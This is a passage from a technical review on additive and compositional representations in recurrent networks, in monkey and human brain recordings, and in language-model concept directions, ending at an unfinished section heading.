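dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + c

Here x is the unit's state, c is a constant input, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At a fixed point, dx/dt is zero, so the state stays where it is. Nearby states move toward a stable fixed point, which is a simple kind of attractor, and away from an unstable one.

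| Constant input c | Stable fixed points | Unstable fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.92 and 1.92 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.52 and 2.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 2.58 | None |

Suppose the unit starts at −0.2. Without input, it is left of the unstable point, so the state moves to −1.92. An input of 0.3 shifts the unstable point to −0.32, so the same starting state is now to its right and moves to 2.26. A small shift in the fixed points has reversed the outcome. As the input rises past about 0.53, the left stable point and the unstable point merge and disappear, which is a bifurcation.

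If two task factors each contribute an input of 0.3, the inputs are exactly additive. When the unit starts at the right-hand stable point, its final states with neither input, the first, the second and both are 1.92, 2.26, 2.26 and 2.58, and the interaction is only −0.02. When it starts at the left-hand stable point, the states are −1.92, −1.52, −1.52 and 2.58, and the interaction is about 3.7. Additive inputs can therefore produce nearly additive activity when they only shift a fixed point, but not when they remove it.

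Averaging across trials can hide this, because if half the trials end at each stable point, the mean without input is 0, the one fixed point where the unit never settles.

### Shared motifs in networks with 15 tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for fixed points in networks trained on 15 tasks similar to the earlier 20. Within each period of a trial, such as the stimulus, gap or response, the inputs are constant apart from noise, so each period has its own fixed points. A dynamical motif is the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation.

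The motif for remembering a direction is a ring attractor, a ring of fixed points with one for each direction. Activity near the ring moves back to it, but nothing pushes it along the ring, so its position preserves the direction. During the gap, the ring lies where it has no effect on the output through the output weights. When the fixation signal ends, the ring rotates toward those weights and the network responds. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* also describes a ring attractor for memory in a network trained on these tasks.

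Driscoll and colleagues checked whether the ring was the same before and after the signal by gradually changing the input from one period's value to the other's and locating the fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step. They used the same method to compare the rule inputs for Delayed Go and Delayed Anti in a network trained on only those two tasks. While the stimulus is on, an unstable fixed point lies between two stable ones. The rule input shifts the unstable point slightly, so the same stimulus sends the activity to a different stable point in each task, much as in the one-unit example. The network then uses the same ring to remember the response in both tasks.

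Networks nearly ten times as large, and without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain this sharing. Similar inputs and outputs probably aren't the whole explanation either, because Turner and Barak designed their tasks to minimize the influence of correlated inputs and outputs on the internal activity, and their networks still tended to share attractors.

Some tasks have motifs that no other task shares. In the 15-task network, several tasks that involve remembering a direction use the same ring, and the two category-matching tasks share a pair of attractors, one for each half of the circle. But match-to-sample and non-match-to-sample each have a period that resembles no other task's. This may be why Yang, Joglekar and colleagues could not produce match-to-sample by adding other rule inputs, since none of those inputs normally engages the motif it needs. *A neural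 circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar division. Activity in four of its five tasks overlaps, while activity in the fifth, which presents the options one after another, is almost at right angles to the rest.

Damage to the networks confirms that they use these motifs. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one group of units, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. The ring no longer rotated properly toward the output weights, but activity during the stimulus hardly changed. They also silenced a group of Anti units, as Yang, Song and colleagues had done in their own network, and the fixed points of Delayed Go hardly changed. The groups match the motifs only roughly, because the boundaries between groups depend on an arbitrary threshold. Networks with tanh units also have motifs, but these do not correspond to separate groups of units.

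The fixed points also show which motifs a network reuses when it learns a task through its rule input alone. Networks previously trained on only Anti and Delayed Go learned Delayed Anti about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. They reused Anti's motif during the stimulus and Delayed Go's ring during the gap and the response. Networks trained on Go and Delayed Go had no motif for reversing a direction, and they learned Delayed Anti more slowly and less reliably. They developed a new motif for the stimulus period but still reused the ring.

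The network therefore carries out the parts of Delayed Anti one after another, and the rule input has to set up the right fixed points for each. A sum of rule inputs could do this if each one shifts the fixed points smoothly and by roughly the same amount in different tasks. Driscoll and colleagues consider such smoothness relevant, but they leave open why sums of rule inputs work. Their method also follows only a straight path between two inputs, so even if a fixed point jumps along that path, another path might still connect the two motifs smoothly.

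Comparisons of neural activity that ignore how it changes over time can miss shared motifs. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a compound task after practice on some, all or none of its parts. Networks with more relevant practice should develop dynamics closer to those of networks that learned the whole task freely. A measure of how activity changes over time recovered this expected ordering, but two measures that compare only the shape of the activity did not. None of the three compares task offsets, but a task mean discards even more information about change over time than the two measures that failed.

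### When an added input cannot select a task

Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, built rather than trained a network they could analyze mathematically. Its connection matrix is a sum of simple matrices, one per task, each with its own strength D. The tasks share no parts, and their patterns of activity are almost at right angles to each other.

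They interfere anyway, because they share a gain, the average slope of the units' response function. Strong activity pushes units toward the flat ends of this function, which lowers the gain for every task. A task's activity sustains itself only if

D × S × gain = 1

where S depends on the task's dynamics. Suppose two tasks have the same S but strengths of 2.2 and 2. The stronger task reduces the gain until its own product is 1. The product for the weaker task is then 2/2.2, or 0.91, so its activity dies out. A 10% difference in strength therefore decides which task wins, wherever the activity starts. When the number of tasks is large relative to the number of units, many small overlaps add up to chaotic fluctuations, and no task may win at all.

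A modest increase in a task's D selects that task, but adding an input along the task's own directions does not, because the input changes the gain equally for all tasks. This is a problem for any simple account in which adding the right vector is enough to start a computation.

In this theory, all units belong to one statistical population with one gain. Marschall and colleagues point out that several populations could have separate gains, and that rule inputs in trained networks might work by changing those gains. The 20-task networks contain plausible examples, since the rule input for each context task strongly inhibits the other context's units.

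### Instructions in English

A written instruction can give the network information about how a new task relates to familiar ones, which a one-hot rule input cannot. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained recurrent networks on 50 tasks that involve responding to stimuli, making decisions, comparing, judging durations and matching. Each task has 20 instructions with different wording, 15 of them for training. A language model with fixed weights converts the instruction into a vector, and a trained linear layer reduces this vector to 64 numbers. The recurrent network receives these numbers in place of a rule input.

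They trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five without any practice.

| Source of the task input | Average accuracy on untrained tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary vector for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts | 64% |
| BERT | About 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68% |
| CLIP's text model | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| Task features coded by hand | 88% |

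The 39% isn't a chance level, because all tasks have some requirements in common, such as not responding during fixation. The differences between language models depend less on size than on training. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the next word, while the much smaller SBERT also learned to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. (These are all early models, so the ranking may not carry over to current ones.)

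Plain word counts did better than GPT-2, so some of the benefit may come from shared words such as "weaker". The same concern applies to the COG network. But the gap between word counts and SBERT suggests that sentence meaning matters too. When Riveland and Pouget gave the networks the instruction for the wrong untrained task, the best networks lost the most accuracy.

In four decision tasks, the network had to choose the stronger or the weaker stimulus in modality 1 or modality 2. Training left out "weaker in modality 1". When the activity of a network with the large SBERT was plotted on three principal components, the same directions separated stronger from weaker and one modality from the other, even for the missing task. Accuracy on that task was 82%. The network with GPT-2 XL had no consistent direction from stronger to weaker, and its accuracy was 6%, compared with 22% for arbitrary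 vectors. It may have chosen the stronger stimulus instead.

Across the untrained tasks, accuracy correlated with how well a classifier trained on one pair of tasks could tell apart the tasks in the corresponding pair (r = 0.61), a link the COG study lacked. The correlation doesn't show that better geometry caused better responses, since a clearer instruction vector could improve both.

Riveland and Pouget also combined task inputs by addition:

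(weaker in modality 2 − stronger in modality 2) + stronger in modality 1

Combining arbitrary vectors in this way raised average accuracy on untrained tasks from 39% to 60%. By contrast, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues had used a new input to request a familiar task. Adding rule inputs therefore helps with new tasks, but far from perfectly. Combining instruction vectors in the same way worked much better.

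A task mean leaves out some of what these networks do. One unit prefers opposite stimulus directions in Go and Anti, even in a network that was never trained on Anti. An offset between means taken over all stimulus directions would not show this reversal.

Task vectors were also specific to one network. Riveland and Pouget trained another network to describe tasks in words from the recurrent network's activity. A partner network with the same architecture, trained on all the tasks, achieved 93% accuracy from these descriptions but only 31% when given the first network's 64-number task vectors directly.

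### Movements and sequences

In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Harvard neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan called networks like Driscoll's "disembodied bags of neurons" and asked whether one could run a robot. Lazzari and Saxena (2025), in *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement*, trained a recurrent network to control a simulated arm with muscles. The network's ten tasks were straight reaches, arcs and wave-shaped movements, each either outward only or out and back.

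They describe two forms of composition. In the algebraic form, the network groups movements by shape and direction of rotation, and combining rule inputs can produce a target movement without changing the recurrent connections. In the sequential form, the network joins outward and return motifs into longer movements. Different movements share a low-dimensional space, but different phases of a movement occupy orthogonal subspaces. The network could also learn new movements when training changed only the weights from a rule input.

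Averaging over time can make a sequence look like a sum. Suppose four tasks each consist of two equally long parts: a then c, b then c, a then d, and b then d. If each letter also stands for the mean activity during that part, the task means are

(a + c)/2, (b + c)/2, (a + d)/2 and (b + d)/2

Replacing a with b shifts the mean by (b − a)/2, whichever part comes next, so the four means form an exact parallelogram even though the network never adds a and c. This only requires that activity during the second part not depend on the first. Averaging over time could therefore produce the parallel offsets among the COG means, which cover all processing steps, but not those in the 20-task networks, whose means come from a single moment.

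Mixing rule inputs works less well for new sequences. Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026), in *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, tested the movement network on a path made of a straight outward movement with a curved return, followed by a curved outward movement with a straight return. Neither pairing had occurred in training. They kept the network fixed and optimized the mixture of its ten rule inputs at every time step. Its error was still about seven times that of their own network, CABRA, whose adapters they mixed in the same way.

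A rule input contributes the same vector to the units' input at every step while it is on. An adapter in CABRA adds a vector that depends on the current activity h:

h + W_out tanh(W_in h)

The same adapter can therefore push the activity in different directions at different points in a movement. This might help with the abrupt transitions in the new path, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two networks also differ in their training and type of units. When both networks had to select a single rule input or adapter at each step, the gap between their best errors narrowed to a factor of 2.5.

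### Plans designed to add

In all these networks, any additivity emerged from training or came in with the task input. Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Arithmetic*, instead built it into the design. One network, g, converts the first and last states of a demonstration into a plan vector. A second network chooses actions from the current state and the difference

g(whole demonstration) − g(what the agent has done so far)

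For a task that involves taking a red cube out of a box and putting a yellow one in, the difference should initially represent both steps. Once the red cube is out, only "yellow in" should remain. An additional training term encourages the vectors for two parts of a trajectory to add up to the vector for the whole:

g(start, middle) + g(middle, end) ≈ g(start, end)

If this equation held exactly for all states, every plan vector would be an offset, because defining h(x) = g(o, x) for any reference state o gives g(start, end) = h(end) − h(start). Another training term moves the vectors of two demonstrations closer together when they show the same task starting from different arrangements of objects. This in effect trains the network to pass the parallelogram test, so parallel offsets in this system would not show that networks learn them on their own.

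Adding the plan vectors of two tasks can make the agent perform both, and the agent can carry out sequences of skills twice as long as any in training. But a + b equals b + a, so the sum can't specify which task comes first. Devin and colleagues rely on the second network to infer the order from the scene, for example by learning that the box must be empty before the yellow cube can go in. If the scene allows either order, the agent can't tell from the plan vector which one the demonstration used.

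## Recordings from monkey and human brains

A brain region also has an activation vector, with one entry for each recorded neuron. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined two measures of whether offsets between such vectors are parallel, and applied them to recordings from monkeys that switched between two contexts. Later studies have used these measures, or similar ones, on human brain images and artificial networks.

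### The parallelism score and cross-condition generalization

The parallelism score is the average cosine between offsets in neural activity. Suppose a variable has two values, such as context 1 and context 2, with four conditions in each. The researcher pairs each condition in context 1 with one in context 2, subtracts their mean activities to get four offsets, and averages the cosines between those offsets. Bernardi and colleagues try all 24 possible pairings and keep the highest average, because they do not assume that they know the right one.

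Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training, as in the earlier example of training on red shapes and testing on blue ones. Researchers repeat the test for every choice of training conditions and average the results. Ordinary decoding instead tests the classifier on new trials from the training conditions.

A variable can be easy to decode and still fail to generalize. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture C. In context 1, only A brings a reward, and in context 2, only C does. Three neurons respond with these invented firing rates:

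| Condition | Reward | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | Yes | (0, 4, 1) |
| C in context 1 | No | (0, 0, 0) |
| A in context 2 | No | (4, 0, 1) |
| C in context 2 | Yes | (4, 4, 0) |

The third neuron fires only for A, so with little noise a classifier trained on all four conditions can tell the pictures apart. But a classifier trained on only the two rewarded conditions will rely mostly on the first neuron, whose activity differs by 4 between them, and will mislabel both unrewarded conditions. The other choices of training conditions fail in the same way, so the picture's generalization accuracy is 0%, and its parallelism score is −0.88.

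Context does better, with an average accuracy of 75%. A classifier trained on the rewarded conditions sorts the unrewarded ones correctly, and vice versa. If it trains on the two A conditions, it performs at chance on the C conditions, because reward changes along with context. Bernardi and colleagues give the same values, 0.75 and 0, in their diagram of this arrangement. The context offsets have a cosine of 0.88 when the conditions are paired by reward and 0 when they are paired by picture. The parallelism score for context is therefore 0.88, but this doesn't mean that the offset is the same for each picture.

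These are the same four points as in the earlier example of Go and Anti with a small interaction. The picture can be decoded here only because of the interaction, so the interaction can be useful to a brain even though it keeps the points from forming an exact parallelogram.

The two measures can also give different results. If one pair of conditions lies at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and another at (3, 1) and (4, 1), the offsets are identical. But a boundary halfway between the first two points puts both of the others on the same side, so a classifier trained on the first pair does no better than chance on the second.

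### Hidden contexts in monkeys

In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, two monkeys held down a button, looked at one of four familiar pictures, and then had to release the button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four pictures, and the reward changed for two of them. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one picture, they responded better than chance to pictures they had not yet seen in the new context, so they were not simply relearning each picture separately.

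The recordings cover 629 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and two frontal regions, with 335 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The electrodes recorded only a few of these neurons at the same time, so Bernardi and colleagues combined the activity of neurons from different sessions into one vector. This loses most information about how neurons vary together from trial to trial.

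Four pictures in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action. Bernardi and colleagues tested all 35, which protects against the kind of selection that weakens the COG figure.

They also used suitable baselines. For the parallelism score, they shuffled the condition labels separately for each neuron and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. For generalization, they moved the eight condition means to random positions while keeping the total variance between them and much of the structure of the noise. In a random arrangement, context can usually still be decoded, but the decoder does not generalize. A region can therefore score above this baseline only if its conditions are arranged systematically.

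Just before a new picture could affect the neurons, nearly all 35 divisions were decodable in every region, but few generalized. The context and reward of the previous trial generalized in all three regions. The previous action generalized in the frontal regions but not in the hippocampus, where it was still decodable. The parallelism scores were consistent with these results.

This changed when the next picture appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate, but generalization was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the neurons were mixing picture and context nonlinearly to reach a decision. The task requires such mixing at some point because the correct action for each picture reverses with the context, and no weighted sum of a picture vector and a context vector can reverse in this way.

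Even before the picture appeared, the geometry was not exactly additive. If three factors add up, the eight conditions form the corners of a possibly slanted box, and a flat boundary can perfectly separate only 7 of the 35 divisions. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 was between 70% and 75%, depending on the region, and it rose to 88% or 89% after the picture appeared. Bernardi and colleagues simulated 100 exact boxes for each region, adjusted to generalize as well on average as the real data, and none reached the measured decoding accuracy. The offsets for context and reward therefore share a direction, but there is also a sizable interaction.

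The link to behavior is less convincing. When the monkeys made errors, generalization for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. All three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same regions, which is almost as much in the two frontal ones. The decoding drops were not significant, but their estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data therefore don't show that errors accompany a change in geometry rather than a general loss of information about context.

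The left-out conditions were new only to the classifier, because the monkeys had practiced all eight many times. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the measure would also predict generalization to new situations that are not too different.

Recordings from people provide similar evidence. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2023) recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and three other brain areas of neurosurgical patients. They found abstract representations in the hippocampus when the patients performed inference.

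### Human brain images and new combinations of rules

People can follow a new instruction on the first attempt, so experiments with them can include many more tasks. Most of these experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and the activation vector has one entry per voxel.

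Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, had people perform tasks that combined a set of interchangeable rules. Classifiers trained to recognize a rule from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex also recognized it in new combinations. The review *Cognitive Control* notes that follow-up work linked the strength of these rule representations to people's performance.

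In *Compositionality of Rule Representations in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012) trained classifiers only on brain activity recorded while people applied simple rules, and could then decode which compound rule a person was using. We would expect this if the pattern for "rule 1 and rule 2" is the sum of the patterns for the two rules, but also if it is their average or a sum with a moderate interaction.

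A sum of vectors can't specify their order, which was also a problem for networks with additive plan vectors. The brain may represent order separately. Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012), in *Distributed representations of rule identity and rule order*, varied the rules and their order independently. They could decode the current rule from the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, among other areas, and the order from the right premotor cortex. They could decode both from the dorsal striatum.

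*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) measured the offsets themselves. Each of its 64 tasks combines one of four logic rules (such as "both" or "either"), one of four sensory rules (such as "red" or "vertical") and one of four motor rules, which specify a finger. Participants practiced four tasks that together covered all 12 rules, then performed the rest in the scanner. They answered correctly 84.2% of the time on new tasks and 87.7% on practiced ones, where chance was 25%.

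Ito and colleagues compared "both" with "either" by taking the difference in activity between two tasks with the same sensory and motor rules. There are 16 such pairs, and the parallelism score is the average cosine between their offsets. Unlike in the monkey study, the task design determines the pairing, so this is a direct version of the parallelogram test. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and corrected for the number of brain regions.

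| Rules | Where parallelism was mainly significant | Average score in significant regions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Higher visual areas and areas that direct visual attention | 0.15 |
| Logic | Frontal and parietal areas | 0.22 |
| Motor | Areas for movement and touch | 0.29 |

If each offset is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the average cosine is roughly the shared part's fraction of the squared length. By this estimate, 15% to 29% of the squared length is shared. The rest is a mixture of interaction and measurement noise, which a cosine can't separate, so the true geometry may be considerably closer to additive. But averaging only over significant regions inflates the scores.

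The motor result is also the least surprising, because different motor rules make people move different fingers, and this will affect the movement areas in much the same way whatever the other rules are. The logic rules are not so obviously tied to a particular stimulus or movement, so their score of 0.22 is better evidence of a reusable part.

### Pretraining on the parts

Ito and colleagues then asked whether practice with simple parts makes offsets more parallel. They trained small feedforward (non-recurrent) networks on single rules, on pairs of rules, or on both, and tested the networks on the 64 full tasks without further training.

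| Pretraining | Accuracy on the full tasks (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% |

Parallelism was higher with any pretraining than with none, and higher after pretraining on pairs of rules than on single rules. During combined pretraining, parallelism and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations "directly facilitated" generalization.

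That goes further than the evidence. Two quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Also, adding single rules to the pairs raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without a significant increase in parallelism, so something else must explain at least that improvement.

The input is another complication. It is already exactly additive, because each rule has its own input unit and each task switches on three of them. (In the recurrent networks with 20 tasks, each task had its own unit.) Ito and colleagues also added a lot of noise to the input when they measured parallelism. A network that only learned to filter out this noise would score higher, even if the arrangement of its task means stayed the same.

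Practice with many combinations can replace pretraining. A network that learned 60 of the full tasks from scratch reached 96% on the other four, but it needed up to 4.2 times as many training examples as the pretrained network.

The networks did resemble the brain in where parallelism occurred. In networks with three hidden layers, parallelism was highest in the first layer for sensory rules, in the second for logic rules, and in the last two for motor rules. In the cortex, it peaked in sensory, association and motor areas, respectively. Any system that turns stimuli into movements through a series of stages might show this order, so the match is only weak evidence that both combine rules in the same way.

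### Shared subspaces in monkeys that switch tasks

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) studied how a brain passes information from one reusable part to another. Two monkeys saw objects that varied gradually between two shapes and between red and green. They responded by moving their eyes along one of two diagonal axes.

| Task | What the monkey judges | Response |
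|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Axis 1 |
| C1 | Color | Axis 1 |
| C2 | Color | Axis 2 |

C1 therefore combines the color judgment from C2 with the responses from S1. The monkeys did one task at a time, and it changed without a cue once they performed well enough. The axis also changed at every switch, so they recognized C2 almost at once, but they had to learn from feedback whether a block on axis 1 was S1 or C1.

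Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 1,081 neurons in five regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In that region, a classifier trained to tell red from green in C2 also worked in C1, and vice versa. The two tasks require different eye movements for the same color, so the classifier was not simply detecting the response. This transfer was weaker and later in three other regions and absent in the striatum. Classifiers for response direction transferred between S1 and C1 in all five regions.

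The shared color code appeared in the prefrontal cortex about 63 milliseconds before the shared response code. On individual trials, a stronger color code predicted a stronger response code later. During C1, color predicted activity along the directions for axis 1 but not axis 2, and during C2 the reverse was true. The same color information led to different responses depending on the task. This resembles the behavior of the recurrent networks that carry out parts of a task one after another.

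The monkeys' apparent belief about the task seemed to control which information they used. Tafazoli and colleagues estimated this belief from prefrontal activity before the object appeared. As the estimated belief shifted from S1 to C1, decoding accuracy for color in the shared subspace rose from 64% to 69%, while accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, about chance.

These results show that tasks reuse subspaces, but not that task offsets are additive. The design doesn't include a fourth task, in which the monkey would judge shape and respond on axis 2, so the data can't show whether the offset from S1 to C1 would be the same on that axis. The transfer of the color classifier does suggest that the offset from green to red has a similar direction in C1 and C2, but that offset is between stimuli within a task, not between tasks.

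The changes in strength are evidence against a purely additive code. If the offset from green to red is twice as long when color matters, the interaction (the difference between the two offsets) is as long as the shorter offset, even if the two are parallel. The task then multiplies the color signal instead of adding a constant to it.

None of these brain studies changed neural activity, so they don't show that behavior depends on the shared directions. One could test this by stimulating neurons to push activity from "green" toward "red" in C1 and checking whether the monkey then looks toward red's target on axis 1 rather than axis 2. One could also test without stimulation, by predicting the activity for a new combination before the subject first performs it. Courellis (2025) attempted such predictions for patients who performed new tasks without practice.

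### Why many tasks can produce parallel offsets

If these directions are real, brains and networks may develop them because they are an efficient solution when many tasks depend on the same few variables, as Johnston and Fusi (2023) argue in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*.

Suppose one task is to judge whether a berry is sweet and another is to judge whether it is poisonous, and each answer depends on a different weighted sum of the berry's color and shape. The output units can only form weighted sums of the activity in the layer before them. If that layer has one direction for color and another for shape, each task needs only its own output weights. Changing the color then shifts the activity by the same vector for berries of any shape, so the offsets are parallel. An interaction between color and shape would help little with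 any of these tasks, so training should do little to strengthen it.

With D variables and P tasks, the correct answers are

sign(Ax)

where x lists the values of the variables and A has one row of weights per task. The network's outputs are W r(x), where r(x) is the activity in the layer before the output. Training therefore strengthens a part of r(x) that has as many dimensions as the answers do. Without the sign function, that number would be the smaller of P and D. Twenty tasks that depend on five variables thus need about five dimensions, not twenty. The sign function makes this an approximation, which improves as the number of variables grows.

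Johnston and Fusi tested this with five variables. They first scrambled the variables into an input with nearly 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units responded to any one stimulus. They then trained feedforward networks on different numbers of randomly chosen tasks. With a single task, activity collapsed onto one line and most of the other information was lost. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on half of the stimulus space was over 90% accurate on the other half. Predicting a variable's exact value in the unseen half was a stricter test and required nine tasks to succeed (r² above 0.8).

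The result depends on what the tasks have in common. Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks that divide the stimulus space into cells and assign each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to different random tasks are nearly unrelated, so each new task needs a new dimension, and the networks did not develop a strongly abstract code. Networks that learned 15 ordinary tasks along with 45 random ones still developed one, keeping the shared directions and adding a smaller nonlinear part. The monkey recordings show a similar mixture, with shared offsets for context and reward and enough interaction to make other divisions decodable.

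Bernardi and colleagues found a simple case of the same effect in a network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. All 35 ways of dividing the digits into two equal groups were decodable, but only the two used in the task had significant parallelism and generalization.

This explanation covers offsets between stimuli better than offsets between tasks. Johnston and Fusi's networks produce all their outputs at once, from the same activity, so they have no separate mean for each task. Applying the argument to Go and Delayed Go would require treating the delay as one of the variables and showing that many outputs depend on it in roughly the same way. The theory also predicts that parallelism in the brain should grow as an animal learns more tasks about the same variables, but this is hard to check because very few experiments have trained animals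 on more than a couple of distinct tasks.

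## Concept and relation directions in language models

Research on language models has its own version of the idea that networks reuse directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept, such as gender or the language of a text, as a direction in its activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. These papers don't all mean the same thing by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings:

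- Offsets between matched pairs are parallel, so that "king" to "queen" points the same way as "man" to "woman".
- A linear classifier can read the concept, meaning that a weighted sum of the activity gives, say, the log odds that the next word is French.
- Adding a vector to the activity changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

The same direction need not serve all three purposes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an offset and a classifier's weights are different kinds of object, even though both have one number per unit. If we multiply the first unit's activity by 10, the first entry of every offset grows tenfold, but the classifier's first weight must shrink tenfold to keep its output the same. For example, an offset of (1, 1) and weights of (1, 1) become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), and their cosine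 falls from 1 to 0.20.

### Connecting the three forms

Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model. The model has an output vector w for every word in its vocabulary, and the probability of each next word is proportional to exp(h·w), where h is the final activation vector. The log odds of two words are therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(w(queen) − w(king))

The offset between two words' output vectors is a classifier for the choice between those words. If all the offsets from male to female words are parallel, a single direction classifies gender for every pair. The offsets may differ in length, so the pairs need not form parallelograms.

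Steering is harder because a vector that changes one concept can also change another. Adding a vector s to h changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by s·(w(queen) − w(king)). To change gender but not capitalization, s needs a positive dot product with the gender offset and a zero dot product with the capitalization offset, w(King) − w(king). If the gender offset is (1, 0) and the capitalization offset is (1, 1), adding the gender offset raises the log odds of both "queen" and "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds of "queen" by 1 and leaves those of "King" unchanged.

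Measuring angles differently can reconcile the two vectors. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product u·v with a "causal inner product", u·Mv, and choose the matrix M so that any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Gender and language can vary independently because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Gender and capitalization are 45 degrees apart under the dot product and 90 degrees apart under the causal inner product, and M times the gender offset is (1, −1), the vector we needed for steering. Park and colleagues prove that this works in general if there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

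We can choose an inner product to suit the concepts because training doesn't favor the ordinary one. If we multiply all output vectors by an invertible matrix and all final activation vectors by the transpose of its inverse, every h·w stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between offsets can change. The offsets for gender and capitalization can therefore be orthogonal in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions.

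The cosine between two task offsets that match imperfectly also depends on the scale of each unit. In the worked example with four tasks, multiplying the third unit by 5 changed the cosine from 0.88 to −0.22, yet the network would respond exactly as before if the weights leading out of that unit were five times smaller. An exact parallelogram remains one after any such rescaling, because multiplying two equal offsets by the same matrix keeps them equal.

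How freely one can transform a model's activation vectors without changing what it computes depends on where in the model one reads them. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product, so one can transform all the queries and reverse the effect in the keys. Yao and colleagues show that angles between queries therefore aren't a property of what the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the activation vectors that pass from layer to layer, so the objection doesn't apply to angles between those vectors.

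### The test on word pairs

To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing it is French tells us little about whether it is male. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors meets the conditions. Other matrices also meet them, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this one.

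They tested LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters on 27 concepts: 22 from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, four pairs of languages, and the difference between common and rare words. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the matched pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Fournier and colleagues had also found almost no common direction for lexical relations, which include the relation between parts and wholes.

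Random word pairs are a weak baseline, though, because even mismatched pairs such as France and Beijing would score higher. Park and colleagues did not compare the matched pairs with mismatched ones.

The offsets could also be used to classify text and steer the model, at least in the examples. The direction from French to Spanish words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. For steering, the gender direction was first multiplied by M. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". At a steering strength of 0.2 it was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five.

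The evidence about right angles is weaker. Most of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". In LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space, the cosine of two random directions is typically within 0.02 of zero. Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling itself can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. But random vectors would not produce the pattern among the exceptions, where the verb forms overlapped with each other, and so did the language pairs.

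The theory also covers only the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest readings and the strongest steering in the middle layers. It requires pairs of single words, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation (2025)* observes that no such pair exists for truthfulness. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models (2026)* builds on the same rescaled space.

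### Finding a capital by adding a vector

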